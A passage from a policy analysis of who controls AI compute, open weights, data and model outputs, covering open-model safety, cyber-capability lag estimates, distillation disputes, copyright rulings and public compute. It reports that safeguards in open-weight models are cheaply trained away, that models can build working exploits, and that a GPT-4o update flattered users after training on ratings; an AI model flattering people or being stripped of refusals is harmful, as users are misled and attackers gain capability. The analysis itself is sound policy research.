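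If each B300 does the work of 2.5 H100s, about 250 participants with seven servers each could train Alder's model in 100 days, assuming they lost no time to communication. They would need under 0.2% of the compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so enough hardware exists. But renting the servers at DataPacket's price would cost about $230 million, slightly more than the $210 million estimated for training in one place. The organisers would also have to detect participants who sent faulty or malicious updates.

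Decentralising a training run could still make it harder for one government or cloud company to stop. It would do much less to redistribute income, because the organisers would have to pay the same kinds of companies for chips.

### Running, adapting and training

Open weights spread power most when people adapt models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. A university could use it on a single graphics card to teach an 8-billion-weight model a local language or a medical specialty, and keep the result. Adapting K3 this way still requires enough memory to hold the whole model. Retraining all its weights at 16 bytes each would take 45 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 560 H100s. Small organisations can therefore control specialised models much more easily than frontier ones.

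Open weights let customers choose who hosts a model and let larger institutions run it themselves. This weakens the model's developer, unless the licence restricts hosting, as K3's does. It also increases customers' need for other companies' chips, so Nvidia and the cloud companies can gain even while the price of AI falls.

Open weights help least with training. A new laboratory can save a great deal of work by studying a released model, improving it or distilling its answers into a smaller one. But the companies that own the chips still decide whether it can train a frontier model from scratch.

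## What can each programme do about an openly released model that proves dangerous?

If Alder, the hypothetical developer, learned that criminals were using its closed model to break into hospital computers, it could ban those users, add a filter or withdraw the model within hours. If it had published the weights, it could delete the files from its own website and release a safer version, but the criminals would still have the old one.

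### What open release makes irreversible

Most of a closed model's protections work because every request passes through servers that the developer controls. Open weights run on other people's machines, so the developer can't see or stop what those people do with the model. The main protection inside the weights is training to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, puts the cost of undoing it at a few thousand dollars of compute for one of the strongest Chinese models.

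People routinely remove the safeguards from openly released models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss appeared after OpenAI released the model in 2025. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged them through small changes that standard tests often missed.

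Copies are also hard to trace, because anyone can rename an adapted model and build it into another product. A licence can forbid misuse, but criminals will ignore it.

### How far behind are open models?

A government that can't stop dangerous abilities from spreading might still delay them, so it matters how far open models trail closed ones. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains AISI's method, which is to give open and closed models the same tests, find the closed model that did about as well as each open one, and count the months between their releases.

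One group of tests has 70 short tasks, ranging from some a data analyst could manage to others that need over ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The other group uses simulated company networks. In one, the model must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks, and none has staff defending it. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't try to get the best performance out of them.

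Epoch AI's index of general capability combines many benchmarks. The four-month average lag since January 2026 amounts to 8 points on this index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has made its own comparisons.

| Test | Open model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
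|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | Best open models since January 2026 | Closed frontier | 4 months on average |
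| Epoch AI, hacking index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier | 6–7 months |

The estimates are close enough to plan around, but an overall lag can hide large differences on the most dangerous tasks. In July, AISI and CAISI tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, the leading American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, gained full control of the target in 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

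That gap didn't last long. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release only five months earlier. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish their code, so an attacker can study a fix before users receive the update.

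### What is a few months' delay worth?

Suppose a closed model gains a new hacking ability in January, and an open model matches it five months later. A bank that can repair its systems in a month will be ready, but a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment will be exposed for seven months. If the lag were ten months, the hospital would be exposed for only two. A longer lag therefore helps defenders who are slow but making progress, as long as someone tells them in January what to repair. It helps much less when the defence takes five years to build.

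Chip controls might lengthen the lag for open models. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But another laboratory could release a model in the meantime, so the overall lag would probably grow by less than six months.

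### Amodei's answer to the open letter

In late July 2026, Anthropic published a statement by Dario Amodei responding to Nvidia's letter in defence of open weights. He opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. A ban on open weights wouldn't prevent this, because the government could train its model in secret. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Banning American businesses from using open models would do little to stop attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

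Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Mandatory testing could still affect open models much more than closed ones. A closed model might pass because its filters block dangerous requests. If testers assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards, the model must pass on its underlying abilities alone. Open models above some level of ability would then fail, which would effectively ban their open release even if no law did so explicitly. Anthropic would benefit commercially, since it sells closed models. Amodei replies that testing should determine whether open models are riskier, rather than anyone deciding this in advance.

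He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He disputed its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's supporters also argue that closed systems fail.

The July attack on Hugging Face gives advocates of open weights some support for their claims that open models help defenders and that closed systems also fail. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the attackers were OpenAI's own closed models, and that GLM 5.2, an open model, let Hugging Face analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. But OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards for a test, and developers of closed models could avoid obstructing such investigations by giving verified security teams fuller access.

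Failures in closed systems are also easier to repair. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 within weeks of learning about the bypass in June, while the developer of an open model can't update copies that other people hold. But if a closed model's weights are stolen, the company can't recall them either.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs by field. A software company can often repair a flaw in days. Amodei argues that capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, and that defending against it would take years even in the best case.

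Investigators could settle some of this by recording which model an attacker used and whether an older or closed one would have worked as well. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. The breaches are evidence that open models can contribute to serious crimes, but not that the attacker would have failed without one.

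Researchers could also give attacking and defending teams the same model and budget, then compare how fast the attackers exploit flaws with how fast the defenders repair them. If the defenders usually won with a freely available model, the letter's case would be much stronger. For biology, researchers could test how much a model improves beginners' results on harmless laboratory tasks. A large improvement would support Amodei's case, because biological defences are slow.

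### Testing before release

Liberal regulators would try to find the danger before anyone published the weights. If Alder wanted to release a model openly, evaluators could test a version with its safeguards removed, since criminals would probably have such a version soon after release. OpenAI ran a similar test before it released gpt-oss. It trained a copy to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the copy wasn't substantially more dangerous than existing models. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues.

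A legal requirement would fix this for developers the law can reach. Washington and Brussels can't inspect Moonshot's offices in China, but they can set conditions for selling its models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model and allowing only those that pass onto the market. Moonshot would have some reason to cooperate, because it wants a share of American cloud companies' revenue from K3. But if it published a model that failed the tests, people could still download it from a server elsewhere.

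Beijing could stop Moonshot from publishing at all, perhaps through its proposed export controls. Amodei therefore concedes that testing would work only if it were global and included China. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-designed biological weapons is possible because such weapons threaten China too. Uren doubts that the Chinese government will put up for long with the release of increasingly powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

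Governments can still test a foreign model after its release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Defenders can use such findings to prepare, but nobody can withdraw the model.

### Banning Chinese models

American nationalists have looked for ways to keep Chinese models out of the country. In 2025, officials considered adding several Chinese laboratories to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that companies need a licence to supply with controlled American goods. They also considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked both ideas, according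 to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

By June 2026, a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Kimi K3 revived the debate in July. Senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. After protests from Silicon Valley, they turned instead to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

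Blacklisting a developer may also achieve less than it seems to. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when Hugging Face used GLM 5.2. The list restricts what companies may supply to Zhipu, so it doesn't by itself stop Americans from downloading models that Zhipu has published.

A full ban would bind lawful businesses and American hosting platforms, but a criminal could still download the weights abroad or keep an existing copy. The ban would also remove some of the cheapest competition to OpenAI and Anthropic. Making hosts liable would be milder, but it would favour Amazon and Microsoft over smaller cloud providers that couldn't pay a large claim.

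The government had imposed no general ban by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Congress was considering narrower limits on what the government itself buys:

- The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also exclude software built on those models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
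- Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs.

Neither was law at that point. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

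Derived models matter because buyers may not know what their software contains. Senator Cotton's office has complained that defence contractors write military software with tools from Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi. Procurement rules can protect a ministry from hidden weaknesses in such tools, but they cannot stop an attacker from running Kimi on his own machine.

Another nationalist option is to pay for safer competitors. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the US government promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, to be paid only once they deliver open models that meet performance and safety standards. Businesses might then choose the American models, and other countries could copy their safeguards, but criminals would still choose whichever model helped them most. The money would also increase demand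 for chips without changing who owns them.

### Defence and liability after release

Many libertarians accept that dangerous models will spread and would concentrate on limiting the harm and punishing those who cause it. Companies can fix software flaws faster and use AI to find them before attackers do. Firms that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which works whether the customer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook.

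Punishment works, but slowly. In July 2026, British courts sentenced two members of the hacking group Scattered Spider to five and a half years in prison for breaching Transport for London's network in 2024. By then, according to the US Justice Department, the group had taken part in more than 100 intrusions that led to over $100 million in ransom payments (Uren). Police also have little hope of arresting a foreign intelligence officer, and imprisoning someone who caused a pandemic wouldn't stop it from spreading.

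Developers could also be held liable for the harm their models cause. Suppose someone removes the safeguards from Alder's open model and uses it to cause $2 billion of damage. If Alder had to pay however careful it had been, few smaller companies would risk releasing a capable model. If it had to pay only when it had skipped reasonable tests, it could still release models openly but would have a reason to test them first. Neither rule would have much effect on a Chinese developer with no American assets.

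### Staged release and separable abilities

Some proposals would allow open release but not leave the decision entirely to developers. Özcan and colleagues suggest a tiered system with stricter conditions for more capable models. Developers would publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could control the risks. For the most sensitive models, verified users might get the weights for approved purposes.

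Alder could also release a model in stages. It might keep the model closed for six months, give hospitals and software companies early access so they could repair flaws, and then publish the weights. By then, other open models might have similar abilities, so Alder's release would add less danger. The plan would fail if a competitor published an equally dangerous model in the first month or a verified user leaked the weights.

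Developers may also be able to make the public version less dangerous. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the hazardous ability in its weights. Modular training is meant to confine that ability to a separate part, which the developer can leave out of the public release. A user couldn't then restore the ability just by removing a safeguard, though someone with suitable data and compute might train it back in. Amodei calls recent work on modular training by AE Studio and Anthropic promising.

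Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that critics of related techniques say these either damage useful abilities or are too easy to circumvent. Knowledge about dangerous viruses, which few users need, is probably easier to separate than knowledge about hacking, which overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can't recognise security flaws would also be less useful to a hospital trying to fix them.

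## Who controls the data, and what would each programme change?

A developer that wants to keep knowledge of dangerous viruses out of its model has to control what goes into the training data. Control of data is less concentrated than control of compute, partly because any number of companies can train on the same web page, while a chip can do only one company's work at a time. But some kinds of data are much easier than others to keep from competitors.

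### Five kinds of data

The public web is the easiest data to get. Common Crawl, an American non-profit, has copied billions of pages since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Website owners are becoming less willing to allow copying. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that, in a single year, more than 28% of the best-maintained sources in one widely used web dataset had told AI crawlers not to copy them. Companies that had already copied those sites could keep their copies, so the restrictions affect newcomers most.

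Owners of large archives, such as news publishers, sell access to them, sometimes without holding the copyright. Reddit's users own what they write, but Reddit controls bulk access to it and reportedly charges Google $60 million a year.

| Kind of data | Who holds it | What "ownership" amounts to | How exclusive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web | Millions of sites, and anyone who has copied them | Copyright in most of the text, but not in the facts | Low, but rising as sites block crawlers |
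| Licensed archives | Publishers, image libraries and forums | Copyright, or practical control over bulk access | Moderate, since the holder can sell to several buyers |
| Records of users' interactions | The company that runs the service | Practical control, limited by users' privacy rights | High |
| Confidential business and government records | Banks, hospitals, factories and ministries | Trade-secret law, contracts and duties of confidence | Very high |
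| Outputs of other models | The developer, and each user who receives an answer | Mostly contract | Low once users have the answers |

Nobody owns interaction records, such as prompts, clicks and corrections, in the way that a company owns a data centre. A user can have a legal right to see or delete a conversation, but the company that holds the records decides whether a competitor can study a million conversations.

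### Do more users make a better model?

Records of use matter because they can help a company improve its product. If Alder, the hypothetical developer, sold a coding assistant, it could record which suggestions programmers accepted or deleted and train the next version on those records. A better assistant would attract more programmers, who would produce more records, while a rival with no customers would have no such records to start from.

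The coding company Cursor provides some of the best evidence that the loop exists. In 2025 it was retraining its code-completion model on users' reactions to more than 400 million requests a day. After one update, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Search engines have a similar loop. In 2024 the American judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this helped it produce better results. He later ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, and Google appealed.

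Other evidence suggests that extra data soon becomes less useful. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found in 2017 that search engines which kept their records for less time did not become measurably less accurate. When OpenAI first trained a model to follow instructions, it used about 13,000 prompts with example answers and 33,000 with ranked ones. People preferred the answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but a start-up could pay people to write that many.

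Suppose each doubling of a company's records cut its errors by 10%. If Alder had 1,000 times as many records as a rival, or about ten doublings, it would make about 35% as many errors as the rival (0.9^10). The rival could close more than half of that gap by increasing its records to 3% of Alder's total.

User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had caused the model to flatter people. It blamed the flattery partly on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

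Moonshot's Kimi K3 is further evidence against a strong loop in general-purpose models. Moonshot has far fewer users than OpenAI, but Hu Dingkun (胡定坤, 2026) reports in *正听丨美政客炒作Kimi K3蒸馏Fable很外行* that K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, said in July 2026 that the world's supply of usable training data was nearly exhausted. He also said that a new training method let the company get as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. If so, better methods can partly make up for less data. The loop is probably strongest in specialised products such as code completion, where users' reactions quickly show whether an answer worked.

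### Privacy, access and disclosure

Liberal regulators try to limit what companies can do with data and to give other people access to it. These aims can conflict. The EU's GDPR makes it hard for Alder to sell identifiable chat records to a competitor, which protects users but also leaves Alder as the only company that can learn from those records. Users can ask Alder to delete their chats, but it's much harder to remove their influence from weights that Alder has already trained.

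The GDPR also lets people take some of their data elsewhere. A user could move years of conversations to another chatbot, which could then give her more personal answers. But the new company would need a very large number of people to do the same before it had records comparable to Alder's.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further for machines connected to the internet. A farmer can require a tractor's manufacturer to send the data the tractor collects to a start-up that predicts breakdowns. The start-up may not use the data to build a competing tractor. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft cannot receive data this way because the EU has designated them as gatekeepers. The manufacturer keeps its own copy of any data it shares. The Act does not give rival chatbots access to ChatGPT's conversations.

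The AI Act's training-data summaries are meant to help copyright holders find out whether developers have used their work. Under the Commission's template, developers list their main datasets and the websites they used most heavily. For a large developer, those are the top 10% of the sites it crawled, measured by amount of content. Developers also state whether they used licensed archives, customers' data or the outputs of other models. A newspaper could learn that Alder crawled its website, but a novelist probably couldn't tell whether Alder had used her book.

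### Is training on copyrighted work fair use?

American copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts consider four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Dozens of copyright owners have sued AI companies, and the rulings so far differ.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use. He also allowed the company to buy printed books and scan them. But he found that it had broken the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". Two days later, another California judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to their market. Chhabria thought training on books without permission would often be illegal, because a model could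 flood the market with competing works.

Anthropic settled the lawsuit over the pirated books before a trial that could have cost it hundreds of billions of dollars. A judge gave final approval to the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). She awarded the authors' lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. Some authors and publishers opted out, and their separate lawsuits were still under way.

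The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have filed claims for about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Most of the 7 million pirated copies didn't qualify, partly because the settlement excluded duplicates and books without timely US copyright registration. The money compensates copyright owners for piracy and does not license future training. The settlement also ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's view of fair use.

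On 29 September 2026, the federal Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. It ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The lower court had found that two of the four fair-use factors, the purpose of the use and its market effect, favoured Thomson Reuters, and that the other two favoured Ross. Klehr's *In a first of its kind ruling a Delaware federal court rejects* explains that the lower court also recognised a market for licensing works as AI training data. That helps other copyright owners argue that unlicensed training costs them licensing sales.

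The decision may not extend to chatbots. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that Ross's tool didn't generate text, used relatively uncreative summaries, and competed more directly with the original product. The judges stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though lawyers expected other lawsuits to test the reasoning almost immediately. The ruling also doesn't bind courts in California, where authors sued Anthropic and Meta.

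Copyright groups disagree about the Third Circuit's ruling in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect an expression if there are very few ways to express the same idea. The doctrine might cover a headnote that closely follows a judge's words, in which case Thomson Reuters couldn't stop others from using it.

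### Who gains from paid licences?

If courts required permission for training, developers would have to pay for more of their data. Large archives would benefit first because a developer can license millions of works in one negotiation. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. Adding the $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays Reddit brings the total for two archives to about $110 million a year. That is 0.55% of Alder's revenue, but more than the entire revenue of a rival that earns $100 million.

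Individual authors would probably receive much less than the settlement paid. Alder trained the larger of its two models on 20 trillion tokens, the equivalent of 200 million books of 100,000 tokens each. Paying $3,000 per book would cost $600 billion, or 30 times Alder's annual revenue. If Alder instead set aside $500 million a year and divided it in proportion to length, each book would earn $2.50 a year. A book with rare and useful information might earn more, but most authors could not live on such payments.

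Free use doesn't necessarily help small companies either. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can train on books it has bought, but a million second-hand books at $10 each would still cost $10 million before scanning, and their authors would receive nothing. Legal uncertainty also favours companies with money. Ross closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Anthropic, by contrast, settled for $1.5 billion, about what it would pay SpaceX for five weeks of data-centre capacity at the highest rate it has agreed to.

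A royalty based on revenue would be easier for small developers to pay. At 1%, Alder would pay $200 million and the smaller rival $1 million. An organisation that represented many authors could collect the money and offer every developer the same terms. Small developers would gain access and authors would gain some income, but how much would depend on how the organisation split the money between authors and publishers.

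### Keeping data inside the country

Nationalists worry more about foreign control of data than about private control. Many support localisation, which requires companies to store or process certain data inside the country. This makes it easier for local courts and police to reach the data, and may make it harder for a foreign government to cut off access.

But localisation need not change which company uses the data. In 2018, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store data about Indian payments only in India. In 2021, it barred Mastercard from taking on new customers for failing to comply, then lifted the ban a year later after Mastercard complied. Mastercard had to store the data in India, but it could still process the payments and learn from them.

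The United States decided that data localisation was not enough in the case of TikTok. From 2022, TikTok routed American users' traffic to servers in the United States run by Oracle, but its Chinese parent, ByteDance, still owned the service, so Congress passed a law in 2024 requiring a sale. A new joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%, took control of American users' data in January 2026. Oracle and other investors gained, but users had no more control over their data than before.

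Governments also hold valuable data, including health records and scientific measurements. In 2025, British researchers announced Foresight, a model trained on records from about 57 million people in England to predict their future health. They worked inside a secure NHS system, so the health service controlled who saw the records. But the model was based on Meta's Llama 2, and the American companies Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing. The NHS paused the project after doctors complained that it used records collected for Covid research. Control over the data let public bodies stop the project, but they still relied on foreign technology to build the model.

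A country with its own language has another reason to build datasets. Over 40% of Common Crawl's pages are in English and only about 0.2% are in Hindi, which hundreds of millions of people speak. In Norway, researchers led by the National Library trained models with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. The copyrighted material improved the results overall, though fiction may have made them worse. Publishing such a collection would help local developers, but OpenAI and Google could train on it too. Restricting it to domestic companies would preserve those companies' advantage at the expense of everyone else who speaks the language.

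Some nationalists would relax copyright instead. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), Ross told the appeals court in March 2026 that finding fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. The argument is that a foreign rival may train on the same books without paying for them. Relaxing copyright would give American developers free access to authors' work for the country's benefit, without obliging them to share what they earn.

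### Open weights and closed datasets

Open weights let customers keep control of their own data, as Nvidia argues in its open letter. If a hospital runs K3 on its own server, Moonshot never sees the patients' records. This also gives the developer less feedback for improving its next model, because customers who run the model privately send nothing back. If the hospital uses K3 through a cloud service, however, it has to trust the provider's security and terms.

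Even when the hospital controls new data, it doesn't know what data the model was trained on before release. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data secret, partly because it may contain material they had no right to use, and publishing a list would give copyright owners evidence for a lawsuit. Selecting and cleaning data carefully also gives developers a commercial advantage, which they want to protect.

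The Swiss public consortium released its model, Apertus, in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, along with the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. The larger version was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The developers excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies made before the sites opted out. Outsiders can therefore check what the model was trained on and whether the developers followed their own rules. They can't check this for K3, although it is much more capable.

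Respecting opt-outs may reduce model performance less than developers fear. In 2025, Swiss researchers trained pairs of models with 1.5 billion weights, excluding the opted-out sites from the training data of one model in each pair. The two did almost equally well on general knowledge. But excluding major publishers hurt performance in biomedicine, where a few companies own much of the best writing.

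Rebuilding Apertus still requires compute. Training the larger version took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or about a nineteenth of what Alder's larger model needed. At the rental price used for Alder, this compute would cost $11 million. In 2023, Open Future proposed making more data available to independent developers through data commons, whose rules would protect contributors and require companies that use the data to give something back.

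### Who owns a model's answers?

The dispute over distillation escalated on 22 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He called the practice "stealing proprietary US technology". Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and export blacklisting.

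The day before, Moonshot's Huang had denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited its performance to a new architecture. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that another employee, Randy Xian, argued that the dates made the accusation absurd. He wrote that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days.

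Xian's argument leaves out the period of about three days in June when Fable 5 was on sale before the export ban. Moonshot therefore had some access to it in the five weeks before K3's launch, though not enough time to build the whole model from its answers. Distillation could still have contributed late in training. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would total 2 billion tokens, only 0.01% of a 20-trillion-token dataset, but they could teach a model a good deal about completing difficult tasks.

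In February 2026, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of conducting more than 3.4 million exchanges with earlier Claude models through fraudulent accounts. But US officials published no evidence that settled the accusation about Fable 5. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's open release, acknowledged that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance. Hu points to Moonshot's detailed technical report as proof of original work. The report supports the claim that the architecture is new, but Moonshot could have trained a new architecture on Claude's answers. The training data, which Moonshot hasn't disclosed, would be better evidence.

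Even if Moonshot used Fable 5's answers, it might not have infringed Anthropic's copyright. Several experts Shen quotes say that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and American copyright law generally requires a human author. Anthropic's terms give customers whatever rights it has in the answers but forbid them to use those answers to train competing models. Breaking this rule may be a breach of contract, and opening accounts under false identities may be fraud, but neither makes Anthropic the owner of its models' answers.

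Nvidia's letter defends distillation as a common way to improve and test models, and compares it to how earlier technologies built on one another. The letter treats "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" as a separate problem for targeted laws and contracts. This resembles Alsup's distinction between learning from books and pirating them. An AI company that defends its right to learn from authors without their permission has a weak case for banning others from learning from its answers, but a stronger one against people who use fake accounts to get those answers.

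In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Dario Amodei agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right response. But he also sees distillation as a national security problem. It takes much less compute than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese laboratories partly get around chip controls and stay within a few months of American laboratories. A nationalist could therefore want to restrict distillation even if no company owned the answers.

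Closing fake accounts would still let start-ups and universities use ordinary distillation. If Congress instead gave developers a property right in their models' answers, small companies would need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to use one of the cheapest sources of training data. The largest laboratories would gain legal control over data they now protect mainly by contract.

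## What would public ownership or a break-up do that the three programmes do not?

A property right in models' answers would add to what the largest laboratories own. Some critics of AI policy want those laboratories to own less. They complain that liberal rules mostly govern conduct, that sovereign AI projects mostly buy from the same chipmakers, and that open weights share the model but leave the chips with their owners. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that compute and access to the underlying models should be public infrastructure. US Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies.

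| Remedy | Ownership | Access | Conduct | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Changes only if the state buys the machines | Wider for the users the operator selects | Little change | Chipmakers gain a customer |
| Separating clouds from models | Different companies own each layer | Rival developers may get fairer terms | Less reason to favour an in-house model | Little change at first |
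| Data trusts and cooperatives | Contributors keep control of new data | Trustees or members decide | Contracts limit how buyers use the data | Contributors may earn fees |
| Public shares in AI companies | The state becomes a part-owner | No direct change | Changes if the shares carry votes | The public receives part of the profits |

### Public computing power

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computing, data and models. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024, which reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). Researchers apply for time, and the foundation and its partners choose among the proposals.

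NAIRR mostly coordinates computers that others own. In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it, but the centre will not acquire physical infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft contribute resources (GovExec, 2026), so some of the companies whose power NAIRR might offset help decide how much it can offer. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years.

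California Compute, an advocacy group, puts the federal resource at about 5,000 H100s. If nobody else used these chips, training a model like Switzerland's Apertus on them would take about five weeks. Alder, the hypothetical developer, would need almost two years to train the larger of its two models on them.

California's CalCompute would go further, because SB 53 calls for a "fully owned and hosted cloud platform". The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, provides for a 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts to recommend, among other things, how to choose users and projects. But the section takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and CalCompute was dropped from the state budget in May 2026. An independent group then formed a consortium itself with the state agency's approval, according to StateScoop's *California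 researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). There is no cluster yet, and the consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027.

In November the same agency proposed funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verifiers. If five developers each paid $20 million in fees, a 10% surcharge would raise $10 million, enough for about 22 eight-chip B300 servers at the lowest price quoted earlier. Outside researchers could run useful safety tests on those servers but could not train a frontier model.

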